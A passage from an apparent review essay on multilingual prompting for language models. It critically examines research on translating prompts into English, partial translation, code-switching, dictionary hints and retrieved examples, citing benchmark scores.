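If translation helps with some questions and hurts with others, the model could choose case by case. Wu and colleagues' routing prompt asked the model how confident it was in the question's language and whether translation would improve its accuracy. This scored 82.8, compared with 84.0 for always translating, and they conclude that the model's self-assessment fails. But Korean accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and there the model presumably sometimes chose the faulty native prompt. In the other nine languages, letting the model choose lowers the score by only about half a point, though that is still no reason to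 prefer it to always translating.

Wu and colleagues trained a small, separate classifier to choose between the native and translate prompts, leaving the language model's weights fixed. They ran both prompts on a tenth of the Global-MMLU questions, kept the cases in which only one prompt gave the correct answer, and trained the classifier to predict which prompt that was. On the remaining questions with DeepSeek, the classifier scored 82.3, slightly better than the 81.7 for always translating, while always using the native prompt scored 72.5.

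A perfect selector would have scored 88.3, because at least one of the two answers was correct that often. The trained selector achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement over always translating. This comparison is a little harsh because the 88.3 includes lucky guesses. If a model guesses twice independently on a four-option question, at least one guess is right with probability 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, but a selector would have no way to identify the right one from the answers.

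The selector needs both answers before it can choose, because its most important features measure how many words the question, the answer and the model's response have in common. Each request therefore requires two full responses from the language model. Wu and colleagues compared the selector with methods that use a single final response, so it is unclear whether using the same computation to generate a second answer to the translated question would have worked better.

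The selector looks best with Llama on MMLU-ProX, where it scored 58.5, which is 4.6 points above always translating. Translating only Korean and Yoruba would have achieved most of that gain, scoring 57.3 with much less computation because it needs only one response per question. The comparison somewhat favours this rule, because it uses the test results to pick the languages, but a developer could make the same choice from a small trial. On XCOPA, the common-sense test, the selector did worse than always translating with Llama, scoring 93.5 compared with 94.5.

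Other researchers try to decide whether to translate a question without having the model answer it twice. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides multilingual reasoning into understanding the input, reasoning in the model's dominant language and writing the response. It uses a separate detector to predict which questions the model will misunderstand, and translates only those. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) argues that a separate detector can add delay, so it instead trains the reasoning model to call an external translator when its direct reasoning is unreliable. The method is therefore a form of parameter-tuning alignment.

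### Translating only part of the prompt

A prompt has parts, and the best language may differ between them. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, describe a prompt by four choices:

c = ⟨ I, X, E, O ⟩

Here I is the instruction, X the text to work on, E any worked examples and O the output. Each can be in English or in the source language. This gives 8 combinations without examples and 16 with them. Mondshine and colleagues tested these 24 combinations on four tasks covering 35 languages in total, using Google Translate for the translated parts. For low-resource languages, these were the best choices with GPT-3.5-turbo:

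| Task | Instruction | Text to work on | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Either | Source language | Source language |
| Listing names of people and places | Either | Source language | English |
| Summarising an article | English | English | English |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Either | English | Same as instruction |

The results are clearest for tasks that require the model to copy words from a text. In both question answering and name listing, scores were higher when the passage stayed in the source language, and this was also true for Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral. On Hindi questions, the best combination of Hindi and English scored 32% higher than a prompt entirely in Hindi and 182% higher than one entirely in English.

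Part of that second gap probably comes from how the test grades answers, which is by counting the words an answer shares with the reference. If a Spanish passage contains "coche", a translator might turn this into "car" and then turn the model's answer back into "auto". A Spanish reader would accept "auto", but it shares no word with the reference. Someone who needs exact quotations has good reason to keep the passage untranslated, but the score overstates the harm of translation for someone who only wants to know the answer.

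GPT-3.5 produced better summaries in low-resource languages when it wrote them in English and Google translated them back. The other models showed no clear pattern. *DeepSEA* found a similar benefit from summarising in English first. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) cites earlier work in which translating only the text to English worked better than leaving everything in the source language, both for summaries and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

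Mondshine and colleagues report that the best combination beat full translation in 92% of the languages tested, and beat a prompt entirely in the source language in 90%. These figures are too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 24 combinations using the same 250 examples they used for the comparison. Even if all the combinations were equally good, the one with the highest score would usually look better than one chosen in advance. Chance could explain some of the small gains, but not the very large ones in languages such as Telugu and Malayalam.

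Partial translation also seems to make translation quality matter less. On the question-answering test, the correlation between translation quality and the model's score was 0.23 with fully translated prompts and 0.05 with the best partially translated ones. This would be expected if the passage, which is the longest part of the prompt and contains the answer, is not translated.

### Questions about local culture

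Even a good translation may remove clues about a question's context. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that depend on cultural knowledge in 14 languages, tested one model with the original prompts and with English translations. Accuracy with the translations was 36.40%, which the paper gives as 8.08% lower than with the originals. The paper suggests that the native language itself signals the cultural setting. For example, an English version of a Japanese question about funeral etiquette might not make clear which country it concerns. If so, naming the country in the translated prompt should recover some of the lost accuracy.

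Real requests to chatbots often depend on local cultural knowledge. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100 real user requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4o judged that between 30% and 74% of them required such knowledge, depending on the language. The researchers had models answer each request both directly and through English, translating the request into English and the answer back. GPT-4o then compared the answers. For GPT-3.5, it more often preferred the direct answers in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, but for Llama-2-70B-chat, it preferred the translated answers in every language.

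This comparison puts translation at a disadvantage, because the answers went through Google Translate a second time and the judge may have marked down the resulting style. That makes Llama-2's improvement with translation more convincing. The model was apparently so weak in the other languages that translation helped despite the extra step.

Wu and colleagues cite two other papers that provide little support for their claim that native prompting can work better on cultural tasks. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the language in which reasoning models think rather than translating the questions. On a test of cultural knowledge, thinking in a country's main language raised scores by 1.0% on average in Southern Europe and 2.9% in Oceania, the only two regions where they report a benefit. English is the main language of Australia and New Zealand, so it is unclear what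 the gain in Oceania measures.

In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) used 22 million questions and answers about culturally significant things from 42 countries to train a model that reads both text and images. It beat earlier open models by an average of 5.0% on tests of cultural knowledge. This result supports training on cultural material, but it isn't evidence for prompting in any particular language.

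However, in Wu and colleagues' own results on Global-MMLU, excluding Korean, translation helped more on culturally sensitive questions, raising scores by 5.1 points compared with 3.4 on the others. But the exam was originally written in English, so many of its cultural questions may concern the English-speaking world. If so, translating them into English restores their context rather than removing it. The evidence therefore favours native prompts mainly for questions that people originally wrote in their own language about their own surroundings.

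### Models less centred on English

Translation should also help less when a model has learned more from the user's language. Liu and colleagues tested this with two Chinese models, Yi-34B-Chat from 2023 and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from 2024. On questions from school exams in language and social science, translating from Chinese into English lowered both models' scores, while translating from other languages still often helped, especially for Yi.

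On MGSM, they report that translating the Chinese problems into English raised scores by 37.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 16 for Llama-2, but by only 2.8 for Qwen and 8 for Yi. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of translation, because only the translated prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the native prompt also asked for it, Qwen scored 83.2 in Chinese and 81.6 with Google's translation, while Yi scored 65.2 and 71.2. A model trained heavily on Chinese may therefore still do better in English, particularly on a benchmark that was originally translated from English.

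For strong current models and widely spoken languages, the language of the instructions may hardly matter. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on translating journalism between Spanish and Chinese. The average quality score was 8.33 with English or Spanish instructions and 8.20 with Chinese instructions. Whether the prompt explained the purpose of the translation mattered much more.

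### What gets lost

Whether translation helps can depend on the quality of the translator. On the Chinese MGSM test, Qwen scored 81.6 with Google's translations but only 58.8 with those of NLLB, an open translation model. Yet Wu and colleagues found that translation helped most where its quality was lowest. It raised DeepSeek's score by 14.2 points on the worst-translated tenth of questions, compared with 9.3 points across all questions.

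These findings are compatible because bad translations are most common in low-resource languages, where the model also handles the original text poorly. Both q and n in the formula are therefore low. A better translator would still raise the score in any given language, so translation quality matters despite the second result.

A model can also mistranslate a question while reasoning, even when it isn't told to translate. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, give the example of a Hindi problem about Mike, who has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. Each of the other three sends him two five-page letters a week, and he sends the same back. He takes 6 minutes to write a page, so he spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours, a week writing. When QwQ-32B reasoned in English, it took the Hindi to mean that Mike sent two letters in total, and it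 answered 2 hours. When it reasoned in Hindi, it understood that he sent two letters to each person and answered correctly.

Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check how often translation errors led to wrong answers. When QwQ-32B reasoned in English on MGSM, translation errors accounted for 77% of its wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the shares ranged from 33% to 44%. Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o-mini's assessments 77% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain.

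These are shares of the wrong answers only, and English reasoning still generally gave higher accuracy than reasoning in the question's language. The checker also tested only for missing or mistranslated information, not for whether the model would have understood the same sentence while reasoning in Hindi or Swahili. So some of the errors may be failures to understand the question, which reasoning in another language would not fix.

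Even without a translation step, a model prompted in Spanish may write Spanish that reads as if it were translated from English. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell human translations from text that people wrote directly in a language, then applied them to text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Text that the models wrote directly in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto showed more signs of translation than their English text did.

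### Languages other than English as a bridge

For some languages, a close relative might be a better intermediate step than English. Konkani, spoken in western India, is closer to Marathi than to English, and Marathi has far more written text than Konkani does. In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on translation from English. They gave two small open models the English sentence and its translation into a related language (Marathi for Konkani, Modern Standard Arabic for Tunisian Arabic). The prompts also contained up to five similar sentences with their translations.

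The table gives chrF++ scores, which measure character and word overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100. The second and third columns use whichever number of examples worked best.

| Model and target language | Instruction only | With examples | With examples and related language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes-2-Pro 8B, Konkani | 1.3 | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| TowerInstruct 7B, Konkani | 0.7 | 21.3 | 17.7 |
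| Hermes-2-Pro 8B, Tunisian Arabic | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| TowerInstruct 7B, Tunisian Arabic | 17.6 | 20.7 | 20.6 |

The examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Konkani, largely because they stopped the models from switching to Marathi or Hindi. Adding the related language had little consistent effect, and none of the improvements that Ramasethu and colleagues tested was statistically significant. Hindi, which Hermes officially supports, was no better than Marathi as a bridge language.

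The test conditions favored the method in one respect, because the Marathi and Arabic translations came from existing collections of translated text. In practice, the model or another system would have to produce them, which could introduce more errors. But the models were small and the test sets had only 100 to about 200 sentences, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Related languages have helped more in systems that learn from them during training. Ramasethu and colleagues cite one such method for Southern African languages that raised BLEU scores by up to 5.6 points.

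Their experiment also tested only translation out of English, so it doesn't show whether a model would answer a Konkani question better after translating it into Marathi. Marathi might preserve more of the local meaning, but the model would have to reason from Marathi, which it probably reads less well than English. Al Ali and colleagues found that translation quality is linked to similarity to English, which gives some reason to expect English to remain the better language to translate into for most current models.

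## Do mixed-language prompts and word lists help?

A prompt can also keep the question in the user's language and use English for only some of the words. Bilingual people often mix languages this way, which is called code-switching, so a model may receive a question that is already mixed. A developer may also mix languages deliberately to help the model connect a language it handles less well with English. Or a user may want a mixed reply, such as a message in Hinglish, the blend of Hindi and English common in India.

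Qin and colleagues support code-switching prompting with two experiments in which models wrote mixed-language text. But a model that can write Hinglish won't necessarily answer Hindi questions better when a developer puts English words in them.

### Reading and writing mixed text

Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers*, compared prompted models with smaller ones, of at most 1.2 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned for each task. The tasks use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

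| Task | GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | Best fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging sentiment, Spanish–English | 75.6 | 88.2 |
| Judging sentiment, Tamil–English | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| Translating Hinglish into English | 27.6 | 31.9 |
| Translating English into Hinglish | 4.3 | 13.9 |
| Summarising Hinglish conversations in English | 25.1 | 40.1 |
| Labelling each word as Hindi or English | 80.2 | 86.7 |

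GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than the fine-tuned models in every row, and most of the open models did even worse. But the fine-tuned models had trained on thousands of examples of the exact task, so the gap may be due to that training as much as to any weakness with mixed text.

Newer models can usually handle mixed-language questions, with some loss of accuracy. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, had GPT-5.2 rewrite difficult factual questions as mixtures of English and 12 other languages. Across 11 models, the mixing lowered scores by about 11% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 on the English originals to 36.8, and GPT-OSS-120B from 28.3 to 22.2. Because the baseline is English, these results don't show whether a Korean speaker who adds English words gets worse answers than one who writes only in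 Korean. Bad rewriting explains part of the loss. Native speakers gave the questions that mixed English with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, less than 3 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and GPT-4.1 scored lowest on those questions.

Models have become much better at writing mixed text, at least in some languages. In 2023, when Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked the largest mT0 model to put an English sentence into Hinglish, it often repeated the English, even after five examples. In 2026, native speakers gave GPT-5.2's Hindi–English questions 4.9 out of 5 for naturalness when the prompt required Hindi grammar. French–English questions got 3.2 with French grammar and only 1.1 with English grammar. The models answering the questions still did slightly better on average with English grammar, so a developer who mixes languages to help a model may not want the most natural mixture.

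### Moving gradually into English

Qin and colleagues concluded that no best strategy for code-switching prompting existed, and their comparison of results on school mathematics has no entry for it. Later in 2025, Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, proposed a specific method, code-switching in-context learning (CSICL). The prompt contains five examples, each of which repeats a question with more English every time. The Spanish car park problem might go through these stages:

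- Hay 3 coches en el aparcamiento y llegan 2 más.
- Hay 3 cars en el aparcamiento y llegan 2 más.
- Hay 3 cars en el car park y llegan 2 más.
- There are 3 cars en el car park and 2 more arrive.
- There are 3 cars in the car park and 2 more arrive.

An instruction then tells the model to translate the new question in the same gradual way, think in English and answer. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Global-MMLU. The first column of scores gives the average for French, Korean and Yoruba, with examples in the same language as the test. The second covers Swahili and Telugu, which did not appear in the examples.

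| Prompt | French, Korean, Yoruba | Swahili, Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| Five English examples | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Five examples with ordinary mixing | 73.7 | 43.1 |
| Instruction to translate into English, no examples | 74.5 | 42.0 |
| Five gradual examples, no instruction | 74.2 | 45.7 |
| Gradual examples and instruction (CSICL) | 76.8 | 46.0 |

CSICL beat the bare question by 8.2 points in the languages of the examples, but a plain instruction to translate beat it by 5.9. Gradual mixing therefore added about 2 points in those languages, and it added 4 in Swahili and Telugu. Some of the gain over the bare question may also come from writing anything before answering, since the model's responses averaged 5 tokens with the bare question and 182 with CSICL. Yoo and colleagues report that CSICL still did better when they controlled for prompt length.

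The direction of the mixing mattered less than one might expect. Examples that moved from English into the other language still scored 75.0, slightly above the plain instruction to translate. The examples also don't have to come from a stronger model. GPT-5 wrote the ones in the table, but examples written by Qwen3 itself scored almost as high (76.7), and those made by a simple program that swapped nouns using a dictionary scored 75.2.

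The survey's judgement is therefore out of date in one respect, because one code-switching method now beats both ordinary mixing and a translation prompt. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these results come from one team, which ran each setting once, and they don't establish that gradual mixing is the best strategy. Anthropic's scores also show that the strongest models of late 2026 have very little left to gain on this exam.

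Training experiments suggest that mixed-language text can help models link languages. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) pretrained a small model on 100 times as much English as Chinese. Adding artificial mixed text improved transfer between the languages more than adding 20 times as much ordinary text. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (Asano, Baek and Yamasaki, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on mixed-language instructions, which raised its average accuracy in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. However, *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that mixing helped models trained on English and Dutch, but models trained on mixed English and Chinese did worse than ordinary bilingual ones.

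### Translating only the important words

Qin and colleagues use the term key-information translation for methods that translate only the important words in a sentence. The original sentence stays in the prompt, as in XLT, and the model can pick out the key words itself. *Exploring Human-Like Translation Strategy with Large Language Models* (2023) improved translations by first having the model produce keywords, topics and example translations.

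In *Dictionary-based Phrase-level Prompting of Large Language Models for Machine Translation*, Ghazvininejad, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2023) added word translations from a bilingual dictionary to the prompt. The prompt starts with four solved examples, followed in the same format by the new sentence, possible translations of some of its words, and a request for the full translation. It includes no dictionary translations for the 500 most frequent words and at most three for any other word.

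One test sentence is "satu-satunya serangga yang tidak dapat melipat sayapnya adalah capung dan lalat capung". Word for word, this is roughly "the-only insect that not can fold its-wings is dragonfly and fly dragonfly", where the last two words together mean "mayfly".

| Method | Hints for two of the words |
| --- | --- |
| Dictionary prompting | In this context, the word "serangga" means "insects", "insect", "bugs"; the word "capung" means "dragonfly", "dragonflies". |
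| Chain-of-Dictionary | "serangga" means "insect" means "insecte" means "Insekt" means "inseto". "capung" means "dragonfly" means "libellule" means "Libelle" means "libélula". |

Without hints, Meta's OPT-175B translated the sentence as "the only bird that cannot fly is the capuchin monkey". With dictionary prompting, it wrote that the only insects that cannot fold their wings are dragonflies and damselflies, which is nearly right. The list had separate entries for "lalat" (fly) and "capung" (dragonfly) but none for the two together, so the model had no translation to use for the last insect.

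Such large improvements were unusual. Across ten languages, translating both into and out of English, the hints raised the average score by 0.9 BLEU for OPT and 1.1 for BLOOM, a multilingual model of similar size. Ghazvininejad and colleagues call these languages low-resource, but the ten include Dutch, Italian and Danish, and exclude any language in which OPT scored below 10 BLEU. Gains were much larger on specialised German texts, where BLOOM's average rose from 28.2 to 37.6 across medicine, law, computing and the Koran. The dictionaries for that test came from thousands of translated sentences in the same field, so they gave the model the field's terminology.

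### Adding more languages to the list

Chain-of-Dictionary prompting adds translations in more languages to each dictionary entry. In *Chain-of-Dictionary Prompting Elicits Translation in Large Language Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT extract the keywords from a sentence, then used NLLB, an open translation model, to translate them into the target language and into French, German and Portuguese. They put these chains of translations before the translation request in the prompt.

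The method improved GPT-3.5-turbo's translations from English into 135 of 200 languages, 71 of them by more than 5 points of chrF++. It made the other 65 worse, though only two by more than 5 points. The average rose from 33.2 to 36.5, still well below NLLB's 43.4, so anyone who can make the word lists with NLLB would usually do better to use it to translate the whole sentence. The largest gain, from 3.1 to 42.6, was in Serbian written in the Cyrillic alphabet. Serbian has plenty of written text, so the first score may have been low because the model was using the Latin alphabet until the prompt included Cyrillic words.

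For translation into English, the average rose from 45.0 to 66.1, above NLLB's 54.8. This result is probably unrealistically good, because Lu, Yang and colleagues built their word lists from the English side of the test set, which is the reference answer for this task. They removed the English reference words, but the other entries could still reveal which concepts the answer contained.

It is unclear how much the extra languages help. In one test from English, the average score was 35.3 without hints, 36.4 with a two-language list and 38.3 with the five-language chain, but a three-language chain scored only 35.5. Listing the same words as separate pairs lowered the score to 31.2, so the layout seems to matter a lot. In another test, Ghazvininejad and colleagues' method raised the score from 33.0 to 35.6, and the full chain added only another 0.7.

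### Putting the translations inside the question

Word lists can help with reasoning as well as translation. In *Dictionary Insertion Prompting for Multilingual Reasoning on Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and Lam (2024) placed English words next to the original ones throughout a question. The model then translated the question and solved it step by step. GPT-4o scored 61.9% this way on school mathematics in ten low-resource languages, compared with 44.9% when it translated and reasoned without the English words. In Buginese, an Indonesian language, the score rose from 20.9% to 60.5%.

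Where the words appeared also mattered. In a simpler version without translation or written reasoning, the model scored 10.0% with a word list outside the question, 11.0% with no list, and 16.4% with the words inside the question. This fits the weak results for separate pairs in the Chain-of-Dictionary tests, since in both cases the model had to match the list to the sentence on its own.

These gains are close to the most that any word list could achieve. ChatGPT was given the original English question when it made the lists, and it translated nearly every word, so the prompt contained most of the English question in a different order. The questions were also machine-translated, so the English words could correct translation mistakes. An ordinary dictionary would not show which sense of each word was meant or where the translation had gone wrong.

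The words also help only if the model can solve the problem in English. On another set of maths problems, they raised Mixtral's score from 22.4%, its best without them, to 43.3%. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B went from 4.8% to 5.8%.

### When a translated word helps

A dictionary has to cover enough of the text to be worth including. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues randomly removed entries, dictionary hints helped OPT translate from Indonesian into English only once the dictionary covered about 20% of the distinct words. For the other three directions they tested, 5–10% was enough. Which words the dictionary covers also matters. When Lu, Yang and colleagues dropped very common words such as "the", which made up a third of their entries, BLOOM kept about three quarters of its average gain across ten languages.

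Ambiguous words are a bigger risk than absurd entries. OPT almost never used the false translations from a deliberately scrambled dictionary. But when Ghazvininejad and colleagues gave it one randomly chosen dictionary translation for each Indonesian word, that translation appeared in the output 51.9% of the time, compared with 32.0% without the hint. The model evidently follows plausible hints, some of which have the wrong sense. Supplying only translations that appeared in the reference translation added another 1.1 BLEU, more than doubling the original gain, though a real user has no reference. Lu, Yang and colleagues tried to filter out bad entries by translating each word back into English and having ChatGPT compare the meanings. They discarded the 29% of words that still failed after three attempts.

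Even correct word-list entries can mislead a model when a phrase means something different from its separate words. A word list would tell a model that *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano and so prevent the confusion with "body" described earlier. But for the Swahili *saa mbili asubuhi*, it would give "hour", "two" and "morning", which leads to the mistaken reading of 2 a.m.

Longer inputs should be harder for the same reason. If each translation is right with probability r, and the answer depends on k of them, all of them are right with probability

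P = rᵏ

when the errors are independent. With r = 0.9, this is 90% for one word, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. The real decline should be gentler, because a model can understand many words without help and ignore some bad hints. The experiments above used mainly single sentences and short problems, so they don't measure this effect.

Word lists should therefore suit tasks that depend on a few cue words. A single translated word such as "awful" may be enough to show that a review is negative, whereas a model can get a maths problem wrong if it misses any condition. Cues can also be very common words, such as "not" in "not awful", which a list that leaves out the most frequent words would probably omit.

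## What do worked examples and retrieved documents add?

Besides word lists, which add small pieces of information, developers can add whole solved examples to a prompt, or documents that contain the answer. Qin and colleagues group both under retrieval-augmented alignment, but a solved example shows the model how to do the task, while a document can give it a fact it never learned. For example, a few labelled Swahili reviews may help a model label the next one, but a model that never learned when a bridge in Mombasa opened needs a document that gives the date.

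The survey's school mathematics scores for this family cover worked examples but not retrieved documents. With English chain of thought, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 57.8 on MGSM without examples and 61.0 with five, but the two scores come from different papers, so the gain of 3.2 points is hard to interpret. With XLT, a template that has the model retell the question in English, five examples raised the average from 68.6 to 71.3 in a single paper. Half of that gain came from Bengali and Thai, which rose by 7.6 and 6.0 points, while Telugu fell by 1.2. Eight examples gave Qwen2.5-14B a similar overall gain in the experiment by Yong and colleagues.

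Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement to external knowledge, but a solved problem about apples contains no facts needed to solve a problem about pens. The scores are also weak evidence for retrieval, because they include no comparison between examples retrieved for each question and the same number chosen at random. Other studies have made that comparison.

### Finding similar examples in another language

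A developer may have thousands of labelled English reviews and none in Telugu. Putting a few random English reviews in the prompt is the simplest option. Retrieval instead picks the English reviews closest in meaning to the Telugu one. Searching for shared words would fail, since the two languages have almost none in common, so researchers use a multilingual sentence encoder. This is a separate model, trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

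sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

*Cross-Lingual Retrieval Augmented Prompt for Low-Resource Languages* (Nie, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retrieval method called PARC. For a Telugu product review, PARC might retrieve the English review "Wonderful! Works as stated!" and add "In summary, the product was great." It then adds the Telugu review, followed by the same English summary with a blank in place of "great". The model compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" for the blank.

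The model was mBERT, which has only 178 million parameters and fills in blanks rather than writing text. The table shows its accuracy with one retrieved example, averaged over ten low-resource languages. The last task in the table is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Prompt | Product reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
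| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| No example | 53.8 | 36.3 | 33.1 |
| Random English example | 48.2 | 25.6 | 32.4 |
| Similar example, labelled by mBERT itself | 58.4 | 46.7 | 33.5 |
| Similar example, correct label | 68.9 | 67.6 | 35.8 |

A random example lowered accuracy on news topics to the level of guessing. This would happen if mBERT copied the label of whatever example it was given. Copying would work well with a similar example, because two articles about football usually have the same topic. It would hardly help with sentence pairs, since two pairs about football can have different logical relations. If this explanation is right, the sentence encoder did most of the classifying, not mBERT. Nie and colleagues could have tested this by scoring the retrieved labels directly, but their main baselines don't include that.

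Retrieving more examples raised accuracy on news topics further, up to 30 examples in most languages. Each prompt contained one example, and a program added up the resulting probabilities, because putting several examples in one prompt worked less well.

### Linking the labels

When a prompt gives English examples and then a Spanish question, the model has to work out that "good" in the examples corresponds to *bueno* in the answer. In *Multilingual LLMs are Better Cross-lingual In-context Learners with Alignment*, Tanwar, Borthakur and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to the prompt that states this link, such as "In Spanish bad means malo and good means bueno". Their full method, X-InSTA, combines this sentence with examples similar to the question.

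They tested it on XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter model from 2021, with 44 combinations of dataset, example language and question language. These are the results for Amazon reviews, by the language of the review to be labelled, averaged over examples in the five other languages:

| Prompt | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | German | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random examples | 0.633 | 0.731 | 0.557 | 0.499 | 0.345 | 0.462 |
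| Similar examples | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.375 | 0.557 |
| Random examples and link | 0.722 | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.338 | 0.335 |
| Similar examples and link (X-InSTA) | 0.795 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.350 | 0.337 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. For each label, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct and R is the share of reviews with that label that the model identifies. In the first four languages, similar examples and the linking sentence each raised the scores, and using both raised them more.

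XGLM was probably giving nearly every German review the same label, and the linking sentence led to the same failure in Mandarin. If half the reviews are good and the model labels them all good, F1 is 0.667 for "good" and 0 for "bad", which averages 0.333. Tanwar and colleagues describe the German results as near-random, but random guessing between two labels would score about 0.5. When they let the model answer with the labels used in the examples, its score with random examples rose to 0.441 in German and 0.594 in Mandarin. The model could evidently tell good from bad in some of these reviews but could not use the German or Mandarin label words properly. In the other four languages, the same change lowered the scores.

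The linking sentence helped even when it was wrong. In the four languages where it worked, random examples alone averaged 0.605. Adding the correct linking sentence raised the average from there to 0.760, while adding one with the two meanings swapped raised it to 0.661. So more than a third of the gain seems to come from showing the model which words it may answer with. The wrong starting labels in the PRETTY experiment had a similar effect.

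With X-InSTA, French examples worked best for Spanish reviews, and Spanish examples worked best for French and Japanese reviews, ahead of English examples in all three cases.

### Choosing the language of the examples

A retrieved example can be close in meaning but in a language the model reads badly. Kaneko, Aji and Baldwin (2025), in *Balanced Multi-Factor In-Context Learning for Multilingual Large Language Models*, rank each candidate by a weighted sum of three scores:

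score = α s₁ + β s₂ + γ s₃, with α + β + γ = 1

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity in meaning between the candidate and the new question, and s₂ is the similarity between their languages, based on features such as grammar, geography and ancestry. s₃ is the average log-probability the model gives to correct answers in the candidate's language, which measures how well the model works in that language. Kaneko and colleagues tried all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the combination that did best on separate development questions. The prompt contains the eight highest-ranked examples.

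The method was tested on common-sense questions that people and models had created separately in each of eight languages instead of translating them. The table gives average accuracy for the open multilingual model BLOOMZ and a 2024 version of GPT-4.

| Eight examples in the prompt | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.0 | 73.7 |
| Random, from other languages | 40.8 | 73.8 |
| Selected, from other languages | 45.2 | 76.0 |
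| Random, in the question's language | 52.9 | 76.2 |
| Selected, from all languages | 54.5 | 79.0 |

For BLOOMZ, random examples in the question's language beat the best selection from other languages by 7.7 points, while for GPT-4 the two were almost equal. Careful selection from all languages then added 1.6 points for BLOOMZ and 2.8 for GPT-4. Someone who can write eight good examples in the user's language may therefore get most of the benefit without retrieval, especially with a weaker model.

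When all languages were available, the method still used examples in at least two languages for about 95% of these questions, and most often it used three. In seven of the eight languages, removing similarity in meaning from the sum lowered accuracy more than removing any other factor. The weights don't show how important each factor is, because a log-probability and a cosine are on different scales.

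### Hundreds of examples

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so a developer can include hundreds of examples instead of eight. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) tested up to 1,000 translated sentences in the prompt for ten languages with very little training text, including Efik, Oro, Ladin and Tamazight. They chose the sentences either at random or with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 works here because it compares the English sentence to be translated with the English side of each example.

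These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's average chrF++ scores for translation from English:

| Examples | Random | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Each doubling of the number of random examples added roughly one point. Fifty retrieved examples did as well as 250 random ones, which makes the prompt a fifth as long. The advantage of retrieval had to disappear at 1,000 examples, because there were only 1,012 sentences to choose from and both methods used nearly all of them.

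Some languages gained far more than the averages suggest, and others far less. When the number of random examples increased from 5 to 1,000, the score for Oro, a Nigerian language, rose from 23.3 to 42.9, while Mauritian Creole rose only from 58.3 to 60.8. Tamazight gained most from the first example, perhaps because it showed the model which script to use. Translation into English improved much less. More examples didn't always help, and Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes failed with 500 or more. Ordering the examples from short to long, or the reverse, made little difference.

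The examples came from the same kind of text as the test sentences, and speakers of a small language may not have such text. In many of these languages, the Bible is one of the few long translated texts. Lu and colleagues tried Bible verses as examples in seven of the languages, and scores levelled off or fell as they added more. The verses helped Efik and Ibibio more than the other languages. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) raises the same concern about an earlier many-shot study, and notes that its results sometimes got worse as the prompt grew.

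### Learning a language from a grammar book

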